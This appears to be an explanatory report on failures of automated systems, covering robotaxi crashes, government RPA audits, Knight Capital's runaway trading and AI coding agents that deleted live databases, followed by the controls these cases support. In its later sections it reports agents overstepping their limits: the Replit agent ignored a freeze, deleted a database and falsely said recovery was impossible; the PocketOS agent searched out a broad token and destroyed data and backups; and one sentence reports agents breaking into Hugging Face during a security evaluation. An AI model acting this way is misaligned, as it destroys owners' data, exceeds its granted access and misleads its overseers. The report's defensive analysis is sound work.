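| Case | What the company did | What a state did |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, fatal crash on 18 March 2018 | Stopped all road tests the next day | Arizona suspended testing eight days after the crash |
| Cruise, dragging on 2 October 2023 | Decided the next day not to ground its fleet | California suspended the permit 22 days after the crash |
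| Waymo, flooded road on 20 April 2026 | Limited driving in bad weather the same day | No state restriction reported |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Stopped using freeways nationwide the week after California's ban | California banned its cars from freeways in November |

In the Cruise and freeway cases, the company withdrew its cars only after the state had restricted them, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. Arizona suspended Uber's testing even though Uber had already stopped, so acting early doesn't guarantee that a regulator won't impose its own restrictions. But it limits the harm in the meantime and lets the company choose a restriction that fits the problem.

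Other lessons rest on a single case. Only the Cruise case shows how an incomplete account can add to the damage from a crash, and Cruise's permit might have been at risk anyway. The Uber crash is the only one here in which the operator in the car stopped paying attention, but that lesson is much more secure because research from several other industries supports it. The flooded road case shows that a robotaxi company can restrict its whole fleet within a day, but not how many accidents the restriction prevented. The wrong answer in Austin shows that a remote assistant can cause a violation, but to learn how often this happens, investigators would need Waymo's records of every question its cars sent and the answers they received.

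## What do failures of software robots and AI agents show?

When a software robot encounters something unexpected, it may stop or continue incorrectly, and continuing usually does more damage. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because a program kept sending unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted live databases, though the owners eventually got their data back.

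### How a software robot fails

An RPA robot operates programs designed for people, so a change that a clerk would hardly notice can break one of its steps. Suppose an update to the payment program moves the "Submit" button and renames it "Send". If the invoice bot looks for a button called "Submit", it finds nothing and halts. If it instead clicks at a fixed position where "Save draft" is now, it saves each payment as a draft and marks the invoice as paid.

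If the bot halts and a clerk notices an hour later, 200 invoices are waiting and everyone can see that they are unpaid. If it carries on and the first supplier complains after five working days, the company's records wrongly list 10,000 invoices, worth about 5 million dollars, as paid.

A robot can also encounter an exception, a case its script doesn't cover. For example, the payment program may warn that an invoice looks like a duplicate. A robot with no instructions for this message will probably stop. To reduce interruptions, a programmer might make it click "OK" on every message, but then it would pay the duplicate.

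Credentials are another weak point. A robot needs a password or similar key to log in. If several robots or people share one with broad access, each can do far more than their task requires, and it becomes hard to tell who did what.

The invoice bot can also fail because it uses a learned model to read invoices. When the model misreads an amount, the wrong number goes through every later step undetected.

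Designers can turn some wrong actions into halts. The bot could wait for the payment program's confirmation number before marking an invoice as paid, which would stop the bot at the first saved draft. It still needs the purchase-order check to catch misread amounts, because the program confirms wrong payments too.

### What auditors have found

Some of the most detailed public evidence about software robots used for office work comes from US government auditors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for other agencies, had 119 active robots in December 2022. In November 2023 its inspector general (GSA OIG) published an audit of the savings the agency claimed from them. A second GSA OIG audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), was about security.

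GSA's own policy required three kinds of monitoring. An automatic monitor was supposed to raise an alert if a robot read or moved more data than it should, but the agency never built one. The people who ran the robots were supposed to review the activity logs every week, but they had no access to them. The agency also skipped the annual review of each robot. Staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA removed all three from the policy.

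Dropping a rule that nobody can follow may be reasonable, but GSA still needed a way to notice a faulty robot. The auditors objected that the agency had changed its rules in response to their questions, without fully assessing what the robots needed.

GSA was also slow to withdraw access. Of the 56 people assigned to run 24 robots that it had retired, 55 kept their access past its 14-day limit for removal. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired robot that had handled sensitive personal information. GSA never removed access for the programmers who had built the robots.

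GSA accepted the recommendations but disputed the auditors' warning that a robot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, saying its controls made this technically impossible. The auditors replied that they had described a general risk, not something they had found at the agency. A status page for the GSA OIG audit lists four of the seven recommendations as open.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) knew even less about its robots. HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) reports that the department counted 14 robots in use, but the auditors could find only seven. The technology office didn't know that at least two robots were not working, or that another was doing real work in a test environment. Users of one robot reported inaccurate results and were thinking of going back to manual processing.

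HUD's system could store all the robots' logs in one place, but it wasn't doing so, and neither the responsible officials nor the contractor had realised. The department therefore had no record of error rates. One robot also logged in to a database with its own machine account instead of the user's, so the database couldn't show who had made a search, and users might have seen information they had no right to see.

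These audits show weak controls but not how often robots make mistakes. HUD had no logs to count errors from, and GSA's staff had not reviewed their logs. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) measured how much time a robot at the US tax agency saved when it looked up information on contractors, but did not test whether its results were as accurate as a person's.

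Detailed public accounts of individual RPA failures are scarce. Kumar and colleagues limited the Agent Incident Registry to generative AI and physical autonomous systems, so it excludes ordinary scripted robots and the invoice bot.

A team that searches for RPA incidents and finds almost none therefore can't conclude that software robots are reliable. It can still check its own robots for the weaknesses that the auditors found, and ask clerks and the IT help desk which robots have stopped or needed their work corrected. To find a detailed precedent, the team will probably have to look at other kinds of software that act without approval for each step.

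### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, describes what happened at Knight. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The incident did not involve machine learning.

One of Knight's programs split customers' share orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that years earlier had switched on a function called Power Peg.

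Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the count that would have stopped it.

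The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or around 19,000 per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost about $10 million a minute on average.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails about an error that it described as "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. Somebody in a hurry might also have found the word "disabled" reassuring, even though the emails look like an obvious clue in hindsight.

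Knight's engineers looked for the cause of the problem while the program continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and new orders now switched it on there too.

The previous version was the dangerous one as long as orders arrived with the flag set, but going back to it was an understandable guess because the trouble had begun with a new release. Disconnecting the program from the market would have worked whatever the cause. Knight had no incident response procedures that set out when its engineers should do that.

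Knight also had a 2 million dollar limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but no automatic control stopped orders when the account passed it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Elsewhere in the firm, some trading strategies did shut down automatically when they lost too much.

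An earlier incident could have prompted Knight to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices on Monday morning, which cost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight treated this as a problem with test data. It restricted that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, or what would stop them.

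SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges, a small sum next to the trading loss.

The Knight case applies to the invoice bot even though Knight's program was not trained on data. Both programs meet the conditions that the invoice team found in its simplified version of this failure, such as committing money without approval for each transaction. The real case also shows that a limit has to stop the software automatically, since a limit that was only written on a manager's list would not have helped.

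An update to a machine learning system can also miss a server. If the company runs its document reader on eight machines and updates only seven, the eighth will keep reading invoices with the old model. Tests on the other seven would not reveal this.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application on the programming platform Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and an AI agent wrote and ran the code. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many of companies.

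Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the model's input. The agent could still change the live database because Replit then used the same database for development and for the finished application, which SaaStr had not realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, Fortune (2025) reported. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results. That explanation, like an agent's written reasoning, is weak evidence about the cause.

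SaaStr describes the false statement about recovery as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so the statement may have been a mistake caused by missing information. Either way, a user shouldn't rely on the agent that caused an incident to say what can be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The Stack quotes him as saying the company had worked on changes over the weekend. Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, easier recovery, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. It also gave the agent access to the missing documentation.

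Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit's documentation now says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database and that the published application uses a separate one. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, its recovery guide, says that the saved copies include connected databases as well as code. The planning mode protects only people who remember to use it, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

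### Two more deletions in 2026

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live system of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases from written descriptions. He later described his mistakes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev wanted a second website to share the course platform's infrastructure. Claude had advised against this, according to *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware). Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates it could safely remove, so it deleted the live system, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and scores.

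The automatic backups were deleted too. Amazon, the cloud provider, helped Grigorev restore the database in about 24 hours, after he bought a support plan that adds 10% to his bill. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility for the failure and doesn't blame the AI.

In April 2026 a different agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent ran into a problem with a credential during a routine task. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched the files for a token (a kind of password for programs) that would let it do so.

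The AI coding agent found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token only to manage web addresses and had not known it could also delete data. The agent then used one command to delete the database and, apparently, its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

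The cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data and published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, so the owner could change their mind. It did not wait when a program sent the same command directly. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to the backups.

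Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose. Railway has an interest in presenting the problem as solved, but it agrees with the founder on the main point, that the token allowed much more than its purpose required.

### Comparing the cases

Knight's program and the AI agents failed for very different reasons, but four questions about the surrounding system explain much of the damage:

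| Case | What could the software do? | How fast did it act? | Could anyone undo the harm? | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders with no automatic limit on the total | More than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes | No, Knight bore the loss | Yes, but engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect it |
| Replit, 2025 | Change the live database | In seconds, by the agent's own account | Yes, Lemkin restored the data | The freeze was only an instruction |
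| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Remove the live system and its backups | Not reported | Yes, with the cloud provider's help, in about 24 hours | Nobody stopped it in time |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Use a token with access to the whole account | Nine seconds | Yes, with the cloud provider's help | No, the deletion took effect at once |

A stop button would have helped at Knight because the harm built up with each order. Assuming losses grew evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited them to about 51 million dollars. At PocketOS, a single command did all the damage before anyone could have reacted, so only narrower authority or a way to undo the command could have helped.

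The invoice bot is closer to Knight's program, because each wrong payment adds to the loss. An agent that replaced the bot could cause both kinds of harm, by overpaying suppliers one by one or by deleting the whole supplier list in one step.

### Which controls do the cases support?

Knight's losses show why software needs a spending limit that stops it automatically. The limit should also count transactions still in progress. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that did not count orders already sent but not yet filled. If the invoice company counted only payments that the bank had completed, and the bank took a day, the bot could submit a full day's payments before any of them counted toward the limit. For an agent that manages data, the equivalent is a cap on how many records it can delete without a person's approval.

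**Separating test and live accounts** would have prevented the Replit deletion, provided that the agent had no other route to the live data. It would probably also have prevented Knight's 2011 loss, if the live system had been unable to read test data. A forgotten token can defeat this separation, as in the PocketOS case, so the invoice company should search a computer for stored passwords and tokens before giving an agent access to it. The bot's own account should let it pay existing suppliers but not add suppliers or change their bank details.

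AI agents can also harm organizations outside the test they are in. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR.

**Tested backups.** DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both had backups, but the action that deleted their data also deleted the backups or made them appear deleted. At least one copy should be inaccessible to any credential that can delete the original. The team should also practise restoring that copy, or they may not discover a missing file or a 24-hour wait until an incident.

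Backups can't recover money that has been paid out, but delaying payments leaves time to cancel them. Suppose the invoice company held every payment for two hours before sending it to the bank. In the incident with the new billing layout, a clerk paused the bot after 75 minutes, so the company could have cancelled every overpayment before any money left. If nobody had noticed until the end of the day, the hold would have saved only the last two hours' overpayments, or 90,000 dollars out of 450,000. Railway's 48-hour wait works the same way.

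**Staged release.** Knight installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time. But the stock exchange's scheme started for everyone on 1 August, so the code probably handled no real orders during those stages. A useful stage has to include live work. The invoice company could give a new version of the reader 100 invoices a day and leave the other 1,900 to the old one. If the new version read ten times the correct amount on 5% of its invoices, the bot would overpay suppliers by 22,500 dollars a day, compared with 450,000 if the new version read everything.

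Unless somebody checks those 100 invoices, staging only slows the company's losses. Staging also wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because a trial on one of the seven correct servers would have gone well without revealing the fault on the eighth. A second technician comparing the code on all eight servers would have found it in minutes.

Knight's engineers tried to repair the program before they stopped it. If they had rehearsed, they might have disconnected it first. The invoice bot's runbook puts the pause first to avoid the same mistake. A team running an AI agent should practise cancelling its credentials as well as closing the program, since commands the agent has already started may continue to run. The HUD audit suggests another exercise, switching a robot off without warning to see how long it takes anyone to notice.

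No one has tested these controls experimentally on these systems, and all four cases became public because something went badly wrong. Similar safeguards may have failed elsewhere without attracting attention. Narrow authority still has the strongest case, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem or on the agent following instructions. Grigorev similarly concluded that limiting access matters more than trying to block each dangerous command. A list of forbidden commands works only if it covers every route to the same harm. At PocketOS, the agent used a route that lacked the 48-hour delay built into the safe one.
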